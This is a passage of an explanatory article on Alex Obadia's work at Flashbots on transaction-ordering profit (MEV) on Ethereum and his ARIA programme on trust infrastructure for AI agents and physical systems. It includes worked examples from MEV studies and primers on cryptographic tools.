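# Alex Obadia and ARIA's Trust Everything, Everywhere: from Flashbots to infrastructure for AI agents

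## Obadia's path from Flashbots to ARIA, 2020 to 2025

Alex Obadia is an entrepreneur and investor who co-founded Flashbots, an organisation that researches and builds markets for the order of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Since April 2025 Obadia has been a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. Obadia directs Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) could deal securely with one another. ARIA's funding page *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* gives the programme's budget as £49.8m.

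Scaling Trust is part of Trust Everything, Everywhere, a broader funding area that Obadia only partly runs. Nora Ammann leads Safeguarded AI, which is in the same area and is listed at £59m in ARIA's *Funded projects*. The two directors also have separate portfolios of smaller projects.

### Why the order of transactions is worth money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. On Ethereum, a user makes a payment or trade by broadcasting a transaction to the network, where it normally waits in public view. At regular intervals (about fifteen seconds in 2019), one participant gathers waiting transactions into a block, decides their order and adds the block to the ledger. Until September 2022, miners did this, competing for the job by using computing power. Validators do it now. They stake ether, Ethereum's currency, and the protocol selects one of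 them to propose each block. Users pay a fee for each transaction by naming a price per unit of computation, or "gas", and a higher price usually gets the transaction an earlier place in the block.

The order of transactions hardly matters for plain payments. But Ethereum also runs smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. Some of these are exchanges, where a bargain goes to the trader whose transaction is processed first.

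*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone selling a token for 2 ether while someone else offers 3 ether for it. A trader can write a smart contract that buys at 2 and sells at 3 within a single transaction. If either half fails, the contract cancels the other, so the trader risks only the fee and stands to take in 1 ether. A trader using two ordinary exchanges may complete one half and get stuck with it. Such price gaps can come from mistakes. In November 2018, a user of one exchange apparently mistyped the price and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, and a bot sold to them.

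Other bots can see the same gap, so they bid against each other in what Daian and colleagues named "priority gas auctions". In one auction they recorded, a bot opened at 25.10 per unit of gas. A second bot entered 1.6 seconds later at 25.00 and almost immediately raised its bid to 28.75. The first answered with 28.81 about a twentieth of a second after that. Daian and colleagues also estimated that bots had already taken in at least $6m from the simplest kind of trade, which makes money in every asset involved.

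A miner who notices the 2-to-3 gap has an advantage over any bot, because they can leave out the trader's transaction, insert an identical one of their own and keep the whole ether. Daian and colleagues used the term "miner extractable value", or MEV, for the profit a miner can make from this advantage. The M now usually stands for "maximal", and the term means the most profit that can be made by adding, leaving out or reordering transactions on a blockchain.

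Daian and colleagues worried more about the security of the ledger than about fairness between traders. If an old block contains a large enough prize, a miner has a reason to rebuild the chain from that point and take the prize, which undoes transactions that everyone had treated as settled. They called this a time-bandit attack and calculated that the sums on Ethereum in 2019 were already enough to pay for one.

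### The founding of Flashbots and its auction

Flashbots introduced itself in November 2020 with a general essay and a technical companion on an Ethereum research forum, both titled *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*. The group had grown out of a research collective called the MEV Pi-Rate Ship and had support from the investment firm Paradigm.

The essay describes two ways bots competed. In frontrunning, a bot outbids a pending transaction to land ahead of it. In backrunning, a bot bids slightly less than the pending transaction to land immediately behind it, for instance to liquidate a loan that a price update has just left short of collateral. Both methods flood the network with bids, and losing bids can still take up room in blocks. From a scan of 443,000 blocks, Flashbots estimated that failed or inefficient extraction had wasted the equivalent of about 10,000 blocks, and that removing the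 waste would raise Ethereum's capacity by at least 2.4%. Bots were making at least 0.34 ether per block from arbitrage and liquidations, of which only 18.7% reached miners as fees.

If traders were keeping about four-fifths of the money, miners had good reason to want a larger share, and large traders had good reason to offer them one in private. Flashbots reported that private channels between traders and miners were already being built. Such channels exclude small traders and small miners, so over time large miners would earn more per block than small ones and gain more control of the ledger.

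Flashbots set itself three aims: "Illuminate the Dark Forest", "Democratize Extraction" and "Distribute Benefits". For the first, it released MEV-Inspect, a program that reads past blocks and classifies what the bots did (Daian and colleagues had earlier run a public dashboard of bidding wars). For the second, it released MEV-Geth, a modified version of the most common Ethereum software. It had no tool yet for the third, but it expected that "some" of the value would have to go back to users and to the upkeep of the system.

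MEV-Geth replaced the open bidding war with a sealed-bid auction, which works as follows. A trader, whom Flashbots calls a searcher, looks for an opportunity and puts together a bundle: a list of signed transactions in a fixed order, valid for one particular block. The searcher sends the bundle straight to miners, so rival searchers do not see it. Each miner scores the bundles that arrive, puts the best one at the top of the block and discards the rest. The score is the payment per unit of gas:

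score = (direct payment to the miner + total gas fees) ÷ total gas used

Suppose two searchers find the 2-to-3 gap. One offers the miner 0.6 ether for a bundle that uses 200,000 units of gas. The other offers 0.7 ether, but its less efficient contract uses 350,000. The first bid is worth 3 millionths of an ether per unit of gas and the second is worth 2 millionths, so the smaller payment wins because it leaves more of the block free for other fee-paying transactions. The losing searcher pays nothing, and its bundle takes up no space in the block.

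Flashbots compared the design with the two arrangements it hoped to displace:

| Property | Open bidding war | Private pool | MEV-Geth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone, with no intermediary able to censor | Yes | No | Yes |
| No needless congestion | No | No | Yes |
| Trade stays out of public view until it is in a block | No | Yes | Yes |
| Losing bids stay out of public view | No | No | Yes |
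| Trade stays hidden even from miners and gateways | No | No | No |
| Profit is safe from a rewritten history | No | No | No |

The problems in the two bottom rows are the serious ones. A miner could open a searcher's bundle, copy the strategy and take the profit, and the only deterrent was that searchers would stop sending bundles to a miner who did so. The auction also did nothing to stop time-bandit attacks, the original security worry. Flashbots acknowledged these problems and expected that hiding bundles from miners would take "some sort of private computation", meaning secure hardware or cryptography that computes on hidden data. It made research on this a core objective. Both kinds of tool also appear in Obadia's ARIA programme.

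It is hard to tell how much of this was Obadia's own work. The founding posts list five stewards, Scott Bigelow, Phil Daian, Stephane Gosselin, Obadia and Tina Zhen, without specifying what each did. Flashbots' forum credits the technical post to Stephane Gosselin (2020) alone. Columbia Engineering's *Alex Obadia*, a speaker's biography from the Flashbots years, describes Obadia as a co-founder, steward and researcher. It mentions research on MEV after Ethereum's move to staking and on MEV across several blockchains, but not the auction.

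The bots, the bidding wars and the term "MEV" all existed at least a year and a half before Flashbots, although Obadia's official biography in ARIA's *Our team* states that research and development at Flashbots "sparked the 'MEV' industry". Flashbots does have a direct link to the earlier work, because Daian, the first author of the 2019 paper that coined the term, became one of its five stewards. Flashbots added a common marketplace, which spread quickly. By its own account, it had signed up mining pools with more than 84% of Ethereum's computing power by April 2021.

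### Whether to run a market in extraction at all

Critics can object that a marketplace for MEV makes a dubious practice respectable. Some extraction is useful. Traders who profit from a price gap between two exchanges bring the prices back together, and some exchange designs depend on them to do it constantly. Other extraction takes money from users. In a "sandwich", a bot buys just before a user's purchase, lets the purchase push the price up and sells just after it. MEV-Geth's scoring rule treats both kinds the same because it counts only payment and gas.

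In the technical post, Flashbots promised a paper on ethics that would address questions including whether anyone should build a good auction for transaction order at all, and "Should we allow for any MEV on the system?" Its working answer was that extraction would continue regardless. Flashbots argued that MEV risked becoming "an insiders' game" without open and neutral infrastructure.

This is a fairly good answer to "why not just refuse?" A miner who refuses to extract MEV earns less than one who extracts it, and the richer miner can buy more computing power and win more blocks, so if scrupulous miners abstain, the others gain control of the ledger. Tom Schmidt, who invests for the crypto fund Dragonfly, repeats this argument and credits it to Daian in *We Live In A Mempool*, a Dragonfly Research article from July 2021. But the argument is about who gets to extract, and it does little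 to address the harm to a user whose trade is sandwiched, who loses the same amount whether the bot won an open auction or a private one. Flashbots released its tools for users later. Protect, which lets people send trades without exposing them to frontrunners, came out in October 2021, and MEV-Share, which refunds users part of the MEV their trades create, followed in April 2023.

Despite a title that suggests an attack on Flashbots, Schmidt's article credits the auction with lowering fees for ordinary users and says that it "should be great" in theory. In practice, Schmidt considers it "an optical nightmare", because some people had suggested that taking part might legally make miners money transmitters or make them liable for hacks. Schmidt's main disagreement with Flashbots is over whether MEV is a "crisis". Schmidt treats it as evolutionary pressure on the designers of exchanges and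 lending services, who can keep the value for themselves or design it away. For instance, an exchange can quote a price that only one named address may accept, so a frontrunner has nothing to copy. Schmidt reported that exchanges of this type, counting trades that came through aggregators, already handled more volume than several of the best-known older ones.

Both views can be right for different parts of the system. Better design can reduce the profit available on a given exchange, but whoever orders the transactions still gets the first chance to take what remains.

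### Departure in June 2023

Flashbots' success made it an intermediary. In the first design, searchers sent bundles directly to miners. From January 2021, a Flashbots relay collected the bundles and passed them on, which put the organisation between traders and most of Ethereum's miners. After Ethereum moved to staking in September 2022, Flashbots offered MEV-Boost, software that lets validators buy ready-made blocks from specialist builders. Relays sit between validators and builders, and both have to trust them. Flashbots ran a relay and what its own history called the leading builder. It reported that by mid-2023, four relays had 80% of the relay market and five builders had 80% of the builder market.

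Obadia left Flashbots on 20 June 2023, after almost three years. They posted their farewell letter to the team on Twitter, and The Block's *Flashbots co-founder warns of 'serious challenges' beyond MEV bots in departure letter* (2023) quotes much of it. Obadia wrote that the system was still vulnerable to centralisation for two reasons. One was cross-domain MEV, the profit available to someone who can act on two or more blockchains or exchanges together. The other was exclusive order flow, in which a wallet or trading service sends its users' transactions to only one builder. That builder can then make more valuable blocks than its rivals, win more often and attract even more exclusive deals.

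Flashbots' *The Future of MEV is SUAVE* had already named the same two threats in November 2022, when the organisation announced a shared system for block building across chains. In a sharper passage, Obadia wrote that because Flashbots had become an incumbent, "we now also need to protect the system against ourselves", or risk becoming "the very Moloch we're fighting against". In crypto circles, Moloch is a common nickname for a situation in which everyone follows their own incentives to a result that nobody wanted.

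An organisation that wants to keep a market open has to run some of its infrastructure, and the more people use that infrastructure, the more the market depends on whoever runs it. Flashbots had said publicly that it wanted to remove this dependence. In December 2024, a year and a half after Obadia left, it stopped operating its own centralised builders and moved the work to a network that several companies run on secure hardware.

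In the letter, Obadia briefly gave several reasons for leaving, "some more personal than others", and felt that their vision and values would be better served elsewhere. The crypto news site Unchained, which describes Obadia as the company's co-lead of strategy at the time, also quotes Obadia as having often had "differing opinions with leadership". Obadia called these differences part of the group's strength, but expected better results from separate paths. Neither outlet reports what the differences were about, so tying them to the warning about incumbency would be a guess. Flashbots was then looking to raise up to $50m at a valuation of $1bn.

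### Appointment at ARIA

ARIA is an arm's-length public body sponsored by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its method, borrowed from the American defence research agency DARPA, is to give each programme director a great deal of discretion for a short time. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and are expected to cut projects that aren't working and put more into those that are. A director picks an existing "opportunity space", ARIA's name for a broad area that may lead to one or more programmes, or proposes a new one. They then design a programme, choose the teams and direct the money. ARIA's job description for Obadia's intake put the budget at roughly £50m or more. Directors with other roles must declare them and agree a plan to avoid conflicts of interest.

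ARIA opened applications for this second intake in September 2024. The main question was what applicants would do with £50m to bring about a step change in human progress through science or technology. More than 300 people applied within a few weeks. Candidates were interviewed by senior staff and then had a technical interview with outside experts. Finalists then spent a day giving short talks and working through group exercises. On 7 April 2025, ARIA announced in *How we found our new Programme Directors* (2025) that it had selected eight people, fewer than 3% of applicants.

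According to the same article, ARIA looked this time for people with a record of building "ventures, communities and technologies", and added a criterion on connecting technical ideas to practical use. As a co-founder of Flashbots, Obadia fits that description well, though ARIA does not give this as its reason for the appointment. The article describes three of the finalists' talks (on birdlike endurance flight, "living" synthetic materials and lessons for human health from insect colonies), but does not name the speakers or disclose what Obadia proposed. It adds that directors would settle on their programmes during their first months in the job. The article therefore does not show whether Obadia arrived with a plan for AI agents or came to one later.

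In October 2025 Obadia introduced a two-day workshop to help shape the programme, according to ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. The speakers covered cryptography, multi-agent security, robots and checks on physical systems. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots gave a talk titled "Hardness in silicon", so Obadia still had at least one working connection to his old organisation.

There is less information about the two years between the two jobs. In a biography published in April 2025, ARIA called Obadia an "entrepreneur, researcher, and early-stage investor exploring the frontiers of quantum cryptography", a field that uses the physics of very small systems to protect information. ARIA named no company, paper or investment from that period. In a later version of the same page, *Our team*, ARIA dropped "researcher" and called quantum cryptography "a keen interest". Both versions mention blockchains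 only in connection with Flashbots.

Both versions also credit Flashbots' software with helping to generate a large sum, "nearly £1.7bn" in 2025 and nearly £2bn in the later version. ARIA does not define the figure. It might be the money that validators have received through MEV-Boost, but the one total available from around the time Obadia left is much too small. Flashbots put those payments at 220,000 ether by mid-2023. For that to equal £1.7bn, one ether would have to be worth about £7,700, far above any price it had reached by April 2025. Payments continued after 2023, and ARIA may also be including the earlier auction, so a broader count could reach £1.7bn. If the figure does consist of such payments, "generate" overstates what the software did, because part of what validators receive this way is money that other traders on Ethereum have lost.

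## Two studies of who profits from transaction order

In 2021 Obadia co-wrote two studies of MEV. One predicted how much validators would earn from MEV once they replaced miners on Ethereum. In the other, Obadia and five co-authors worked out how much more someone could earn by controlling the order of transactions on two blockchains instead of one.

### A forecast of validators' earnings

"Eth2" was then the name for Ethereum after its move to staking. *MEV in eth2 early exploration* (Obadia, Slackczak and colleagues, 2021) proposed to investigate whether MEV would exist there and how Flashbots might work. Obadia and Taarush Vemulapalli wrote up the results in Flashbots' *MEV in eth2*. They expected MEV to continue after the move because the software that orders transactions would hardly change.

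Each validator deposits 32 ether. One of them, drawn at random, proposes a block every 12 seconds, and the others earn small, steady rewards for voting on blocks. The protocol pays for both in newly created ether. Obadia and Vemulapalli took an existing model of these rewards, by a researcher known as Pintail, and added the payments that miners were receiving through Flashbots, which averaged 0.185 ether per block. They called this a lower bound on MEV because some extraction bypassed Flashbots. They left out ordinary transaction fees, which were hard to predict because Ethereum was about to change its fee system, and warned that this omission overstated MEV's share of validators' income.

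With 160,000 validators, roughly the number at the time, the protocol's rewards alone would return 7.35% a year. Flashbots estimated that MEV would raise this to 12.86%, an increase of about 75%. Miners were getting only about 5.6% extra from Flashbots. The gain for validators is much larger because Ethereum creates far less new ether under staking than under mining, so the same MEV payment makes up more of their income.

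The 12.86% return cannot have been calculated from the average of 0.185 ether per block. With 160,000 validators, each proposes about 16.4 blocks a year, and an extra 0.185 ether from each block would raise the return to nearly 17%. The published figure implies about 0.107 ether per block. The likely reason, given in a later article on Flashbots' forum, *Modelling Realised Extractable Value in Proof of Stake Ethereum*, is that the 2021 estimate used the median block. The median is an odd choice for a long-run return, because a few very profitable blocks pull the average well above it and every validator eventually gets a share of them. The study used the 0.185 average in its charts on luck.

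### Luck and the pull towards pools

With 100,000 validators, each would propose 26 blocks a year on average. Because proposers are chosen at random, Flashbots calculated that the unluckiest 1% would get at most 15 blocks and the luckiest 1% at least 39. At 0.185 ether each, 15 blocks bring in 2.8 ether and 39 bring in 7.2, or about 9% and 23% of the deposit. Without MEV, the same difference in luck barely affects income, since most of the protocol's rewards come from voting, which all validators do equally often.

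Blocks also differ in value. In a sample of 100,000 blocks from early 2021, the largest Flashbots payment was 101 ether, more than three times a validator's deposit. The study's chart of yearly returns had to extend to 80% to show the effect of luck in the number of blocks, and to 600% to show the effect of luck in their value.

A pool of a thousand validators proposes so many blocks that luck mostly evens out, and each member earns close to the average. Ethereum's designers had tried to make pools less necessary by paying out most rewards steadily. Obadia and Vemulapalli worried that MEV would undo this and draw people away from running their own validators, giving a few pools control over more of the ledger. They also feared "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the largest stakers grow fastest.

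The second fear doesn't follow from the first, because pooling makes income smoother but does not raise the average. Luck alone therefore leaves everyone's expected share of the stake unchanged. For the rich to get richer, large operators must also earn more per validator. Eloranta and Helminen (2025), in *Impact of Consensus Issuance Yield Curve Changes on Competitive Dynamics*, found that the mean return in pools of 100 or more validators was 12% higher than for single validators. Single validators earned less on average from fees and MEV, but they also earned less from the protocol's own rewards, which have nothing to do with MEV. When Eloranta and Helminen sorted stakers by type, such as solo stakers, exchanges and staking pools, no type's income from fees and MEV differed significantly from the average. So large pools have an advantage, but it is unclear how much of it comes from MEV.

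Obadia raised these worries at EthCC, an Ethereum conference, on 20 July 2021. The abstract for the talk, *MEV in eth2* (Obadia and Salles, 2021), listed the inequality between validators alongside several open questions from the study. One was whether validators would start buying ready-made blocks from specialists with better hardware and software. According to *Effects of Latency Reduction on Staking Revenue*, 91.6% of validators now rely on such outside builders.

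### The forecast against measured rewards

Ethereum had well over 400,000 validators by the time it moved to staking in September 2022, so the forecast for 160,000 needs rescaling. Elowsson explains in *Properties of issuance level* that the return from new ether is inversely proportional to the square root of the total stake. The return from MEV falls faster, in inverse proportion to the stake itself, because stakers divide a fixed sum. The boost from MEV therefore shrinks with the square root of the stake. The 2021 study's second estimate, a boost of 60% with 250,000 validators, fits this rule.

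Cortes-Goicoechea, Mohandas-Daryanani and colleagues (2023), in *Autopsy of Ethereum's Post-Merge Reward System*, tracked validators' income for the month before and the month after the change. Afterwards, fees and MEV together made up 28.7% of it. For the following year, Block Scholes' *Ethereum Staking Deep Dive* (2024) put the share at 20%. The staking company Figment (2026) reported roughly 6% for the second quarter of 2026, by which time Ethereum had more than 920,000 validators, according to Benseddik, Kraner and Tessone (2026), in *When Staking Rewards Compound*. The table sets these shares beside the 2021 forecast, rescaled to the number of validators:

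| Period | Validators | Forecast share of income from MEV | Measured share from fees and MEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to October 2022 | about 440,000 | 31% | 28.7% |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | up to 813,378 | 25% to 31% | 20% |
| April to June 2026 | over 920,000 | about 24% | about 6% |

The forecast was close at first, though slightly high. The measured shares include ordinary fees that the forecast left out, so MEV's true share was lower than the last column shows, though it is hard to say by how much. Block Scholes attributed only 3 of its 20 percentage points to MEV, but it counted payments from sandwich attacks as ordinary fees and missed some arbitrage.

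The "lower bound" of 0.185 ether per block was too high. Elowsson found that fees and MEV together paid the proposer an average of about 0.12 ether across 2.7 million blocks after the change. The median was about 0.045, and fewer than a fifth of blocks paid more than the average, so the study was right about how uneven the payments would be. The headline forecast was close partly because it used the median of a very profitable period, which happened to be near the later average.

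On 11 May 2026, CF Benchmarks' *CF ETH Staking Reward Rate Index* stood at 2.74% a year, including MEV and after providers' fees, well below the rescaled forecast of about 4%. Obadia and Vemulapalli had expected much trading to move to "layer 2" networks, which process transactions separately and settle them on Ethereum, and thought this would probably reduce what Ethereum's validators make from MEV. Figment reports that these networks now handle about 95% of Ethereum's total throughput, so the shift may help explain the lower rate, though there could be other reasons.

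Control of the ledger did not immediately become more concentrated. *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022) found block production 19% less concentrated than before by a standard index. The share of small participants rose from 20.9% to 36%. The largest mining pool produced 28.5% of blocks in the month before the change, and the largest staking group, Lido, proposed 29.9% in the month after, but Cortes-Goicoechea and colleagues note that Lido consists of 28 somewhat independent operators.

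Large stakers did gain one opportunity that the 2021 study had raised, the chance to plan trades across several blocks in a row. Validators learn a few minutes ahead when they will propose a block, and a group with many validators sometimes gets several consecutive turns. In the month after the change, Lido's validators proposed four blocks in a row 1,837 times, and ten in a row four times. Cortes-Goicoechea and colleagues recorded the opportunity but did not report that anyone had abused it.

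### Extending MEV to several blockchains

*Unity is Strength* (Obadia, Salles and colleagues, December 2021) formally defined MEV for many connected blockchains. Obadia was the first of its six authors, who also included Phil Daian.

They call each self-contained system with a shared state a "domain". A blockchain is a domain, and so is a company-run exchange. A "sequencer" is whoever controls the order of actions in a domain, such as a validator or the company that runs the exchange. Cross-domain MEV is the most profit someone can make by acting in two or more domains together. For two domains, i and j:

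MEVᵢⱼ(P, s) = max [ evᵢ(P, s, a₁…aₙ) + pⱼ→ᵢ × evⱼ(P, s, a₁…aₙ) ]

- P is the player trying to make a profit.
- s is the state at the start, including everyone's balances.
- a₁…aₙ is a sequence of actions. The player may choose from Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ, meaning every action open to them in either domain.
- evᵢ is the change in the player's balance in domain i after those actions, and evⱼ is the change in domain j.
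- pⱼ→ᵢ is the price that converts j's currency into i's.
- max means that the player picks the sequence with the highest total.

For more than two domains, the formula adds up the balance changes in all of them, each converted into one currency.

Obadia and colleagues apply the formula to a price gap between Ethereum and Polygon, a separate blockchain whose currency was called MATIC. On Ethereum, an exchange would take 238,172.18 MATIC for 116.97 ether. On Polygon, the same amount of ether would buy 288,033.14 WMATIC, a version of MATIC for use in smart contracts. Take Ethereum as i and Polygon as j. The balance on Ethereum falls by 238,172.18, so evᵢ is negative, and evⱼ is 288,033.14. If one WMATIC is worth one MATIC, the gain is:

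−238,172.18 + 1.0 × 288,033.14 = 49,860.96 MATIC

That was about $111,688 at the time. If the trader values WMATIC at only 90% of MATIC, because moving it back takes time and money, the gain is still about 21,057 MATIC. The trade is unprofitable only if WMATIC is worth less than about 83% of MATIC.

A monitoring tool had detected this gap, and the paper does not report that anyone completed the trade. It would have been riskier than arbitrage on one blockchain, because no smart contract can link the two halves of a trade on separate blockchains. The authors also doubted that any bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains) would be fast enough. They expected traders to keep money on both blockchains and make the two trades at the same time, which favours traders with plenty of capital.

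### When sequencers gain by colluding

The formula assumes that one player controls the order in both domains. Usually there are two sequencers, and they would have to cooperate. Obadia and colleagues write α for the cost of doing so. Colluding pays when

MEVᵢⱼ > MEVᵢ + MEVⱼ + α

where MEVᵢ and MEVⱼ are what each sequencer can make in its own domain.

Their fuller example has four exchanges, two in each domain, all selling ether for 20 units of DAI, a token meant to be worth a dollar. A large purchase pushes the price on one exchange in domain i up to 30. The sequencer of i can buy ether on the domain's cheaper exchange and sell it on the other until both prices reach 25, for a profit of 1 ether. Both prices in domain j are still 20, so its sequencer makes nothing. If the two sequencers work together, they can also buy at 20 in j and sell at 25 in i until all four prices meet at 22.5. The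 paper puts the extra profit at 0.3 ether for each of two rebalancing trades, bringing the total to 1.6 ether.

The authors set α at zero here, but collusion would still be profitable at any cost below 0.6 ether. The sequencers make a total of 1 ether when they act separately and 1.6 ether when they collude.

The cost comes mainly from the need for trust. Two strangers have to agree on an order quickly, carry it out on separate systems and split the money. Earlier computer science research showed that separate ledgers cannot coordinate without a trusted third party or firm guarantees about message timing. If one company runs both sequencers, it needs nobody else's trust, and α drops to nearly zero. If a deal between strangers would cost 0.8 ether, they would forgo the extra 0.6 ether, but a common owner would take it. That owner would therefore earn more from the two positions than separate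 owners would, and could afford to pay more for them.

Obadia and colleagues feared that this would lead companies to collect voting power across many blockchains. Some staking companies already ran validators on many networks. They had three other worries:

- Sequencers might rewrite the recent history of several blockchains, or of the weakest one, to take a past profit or spend the same money twice. Bridges would be especially exposed.
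- Trading firms with fast connections could reuse them on every blockchain and become "super-traders" whom newcomers cannot match.
- MEV would become partly subjective. One validator may see nothing left to take, while the next values a token differently and finds a profit in the same state.

They also pointed out that a system like Flashbots might make collusion between sequencers easier. Easier collusion could help independent sequencers keep up with companies that own several, but only if the independent sequencers trust the system that connects them.

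The collusion test probably overstates the reward for colluding, because it compares the joint profit with what each sequencer makes by acting only in its own domain. The sequencer of i could instead keep some money in j and trade there as an ordinary customer. It might then capture much of the extra 0.6 ether without a deal, and collusion would add only a guarantee of the right place in each domain's order.

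The authors acknowledged other limits and called the formalism a work in progress. It covers a single moment, so it cannot represent a price that moves during a transfer. It assumes a known exchange rate that stays the same however much the player trades, and it leaves open how to model the reliability of bridges. The paper contains no estimate of α for any real pair of sequencers.

### What later measurements found

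The 2021 paper raised the question of how to identify past extraction across blockchains. In *Cross-Chain Arbitrage*, Öz, Mazorra and colleagues (2025) identified it in a year of trading on nine blockchains, from September 2023 to August 2024. They searched more than 530 million transactions for pairs in which the same trader bought a token on one blockchain and sold almost exactly the same amount on another, within either 12 seconds or an hour, depending on the tokens. A co-author who works at Flashbots presented the results at the same conference on 3 July 2025, according to EthCC's *Christoph Schlegel*.

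They found 242,535 trades with a total volume of $868.64m and a net profit of $8.65m, or about $36 per trade, far less than the $111,688 in the 2021 example. The total is a lower bound, because the method misses trades with more than two legs and trades against company-run exchanges.

The 2021 paper correctly predicted how people would trade. Two-thirds of the trades (66.96%) used tokens already held on both blockchains, with a median of 9 seconds between the two legs, compared with 242 seconds for trades that used a bridge. Öz and colleagues also modelled the choice between holding tokens and using a bridge. In their model, the expected cost of holding a token, per unit traded, is the rate at which it loses value divided by how often opportunities arise. If a token loses 6% a year relative to a safe investment and 100 opportunities arise in that year, the cost is 0.06%. Traders therefore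 hold tokens when opportunities are frequent, and use a bridge when opportunities are rare or the bridge is quick.

The worry about super-traders also looks justified. The top five of 9,064 addresses made more than half of the trades. After an upgrade in March 2024 cut fees on layer 2 networks, the largest trader's average share of daily volume rose from 20.3% to 39.7%. Öz and colleagues warn that such traders have good reason to team up with sequencers, and note that several high-speed trading firms already build blocks on Ethereum.

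Trades through three or more blockchains have turned out to be very rare. *Unity is Strength* includes one such opportunity, worth $3,018.56. *Bunny Hops and Blockchain Stops* (2025) examined 12 blockchains and 45 bridges for trades of this kind that move assets by bridge. It searched about 2.5 billion swaps and found 10, according to *SoK*, a survey of MEV research by Mancino and Sevim (2026). Only six made a profit.

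The largest sums come from arbitrage between Ethereum and company-run exchanges, which Öz and colleagues did not measure. Mancino and Sevim cite a study that found $233.8m extracted this way over 19 months. Per month, that is about 17 times the profit Öz and colleagues found between blockchains. Obadia and colleagues' definition covers this trade too, because they counted such exchanges as domains.

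Mancino and Sevim credit *Unity is Strength* with the first formal definition of cross-domain MEV and use its concepts of domain and sequencer. The collusion test has had less follow-up. Öz and colleagues measured traders' profits, which don't show whether any sequencers had made a deal or what one would have cost them. Mancino and Sevim still list the game theory of competition and collusion between sequencers as "under-developed".

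## The 2025 case for extending digital trust to the physical world

In 2025 Obadia looked beyond blockchains and asked how strangers can rely on one another when software acts on physical things. Version 1 of *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (Obadia, 2025) set out the idea. ARIA published the short document on 11 July, three months after announcing Obadia's appointment. Obadia used it to ask for comments before designing a programme of £10m to £100m.

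Obadia's examples are printing a medicine from an online file, sending an AI-controlled robot on errands and hiring an automated laboratory to run an experiment. In all of these, the customer cannot see whether someone did the physical work properly. They might pay for an inspection, or decide not to order at all. Obadia calls this extra cost and uncertainty "trust overhead", but does not estimate its size. The proposed remedy rests on three beliefs:

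- New ways of establishing trust would "unlock the cyber-physical economy". Encryption and digital signatures made possible a digital economy that Obadia puts at £24 trillion, but they do not extend to physical things.
- Formal security reasoning can work for physical systems too. It could start from quantum physics instead of hard mathematical problems, and use DNA instead of bits.
- AI will write custom security protocols on demand, which would make this kind of protection available to everyone.

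In formal security reasoning, a designer specifies what an attacker can do and states an assumption, for example that nobody can factor a number of a certain size in a reasonable time. The designer then proves that breaking the system would require the assumption to be false. In ARIA's document, Obadia writes that this makes digital systems secure "such that no actors can deceive, steal or abuse the system". This claim is too strong, because the proof covers only the attacks the designer specified and is useful only while the assumption holds.

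### Tools for hidden data

Obadia lists three methods of programmable cryptography, all of which go beyond sending secret messages.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without revealing which is which. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks Ann whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. Computer versions use algebra. A laboratory could use such a proof to show that it had analysed its data with an agreed formula, while keeping the data private.

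Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. The computer can add an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4 to get an encrypted 7, or multiply them to get an encrypted 12, and those two operations are enough to build any computation. A drug company could send a laboratory's server an encrypted description of a molecule to analyse, and only the company could decrypt the result. This is far slower than computing on unencrypted data.

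In secure multi-party computation, several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three laboratories want to know how many of their experiments failed in total. Each splits its own number into three parts and hands them out, and then each announces the sum of the parts it holds:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A had 4 failures | 9 | −8 | 3 |
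| B had 7 failures | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| C had 10 failures | −5 | 11 | 4 |
| Sum announced | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The three sums add up to 21, the correct total. Real systems choose the parts at random from a fixed range, so a single part reveals nothing.

Secure hardware does a similar job with a chip. The chip keeps a program and its data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and it signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such commercial chips, for instance by disturbing their power supply.

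These tools can keep inputs private and show that a computation was correct, but they cannot make anyone enter true data. If laboratory C enters 1 instead of 10, the calculation will still run correctly but give the wrong total.

### Security from physics and biology

The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics states that no device can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a copier turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum state can also be a combination of the two, written 0 + 1 if we leave out scaling factors. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the copier has to treat each part of the combination separately:

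0 + 1 → 00 + 11

But two real copies would be:

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

The results differ, so the copier fails on the combination.

Quantum key distribution, which Obadia gives as an example, uses this to share a secret key. The sender transmits random bits as single particles of light, encoding each bit in one of two ways chosen at random. The receiver randomly picks one of the two ways to read each particle, and they keep only the bits for which their choices matched. An eavesdropper can't copy the particles and has to measure them, choosing the wrong way half the time. Half of those wrong choices give the receiver a wrong bit, so about a quarter of the kept bits are wrong. If the sender and receiver compare 50 of the kept bits, an eavesdropper who measured every particle has a less than one in a million chance (0.75⁵⁰) of going unnoticed.

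The sender and receiver still need either an earlier shared secret or an ordinary digital signature to know that they are talking to each other. Equipment can also behave differently from the theory. Researchers have taken control of the detectors in commercial systems by shining bright light into them.

A sender can hide a message by writing it in DNA's four chemical letters, adding a short sequence known to the recipient at each end, and mixing the strand with a large amount of irrelevant DNA. The recipient uses the end sequences to make millions of copies of that strand alone, then reads it. A sequence of 20 letters has about 1.1 trillion possible forms, so guessing it is impractical. But as Obadia points out, an attacker can instead read all the DNA in the tube. The message is therefore safe only while sequencing that much DNA is too expensive, and sequencing has become enormously cheaper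 since 2000. The quantum no-cloning theorem is a much firmer basis for security because it does not depend on the attacker's budget.

Physical one-way functions identify an object by flaws that nobody can reproduce. Obadia's example is a silicon chip, whose tiny imperfections act as a "fingerprint". One common design compares the speeds of circuits that are identical on paper:

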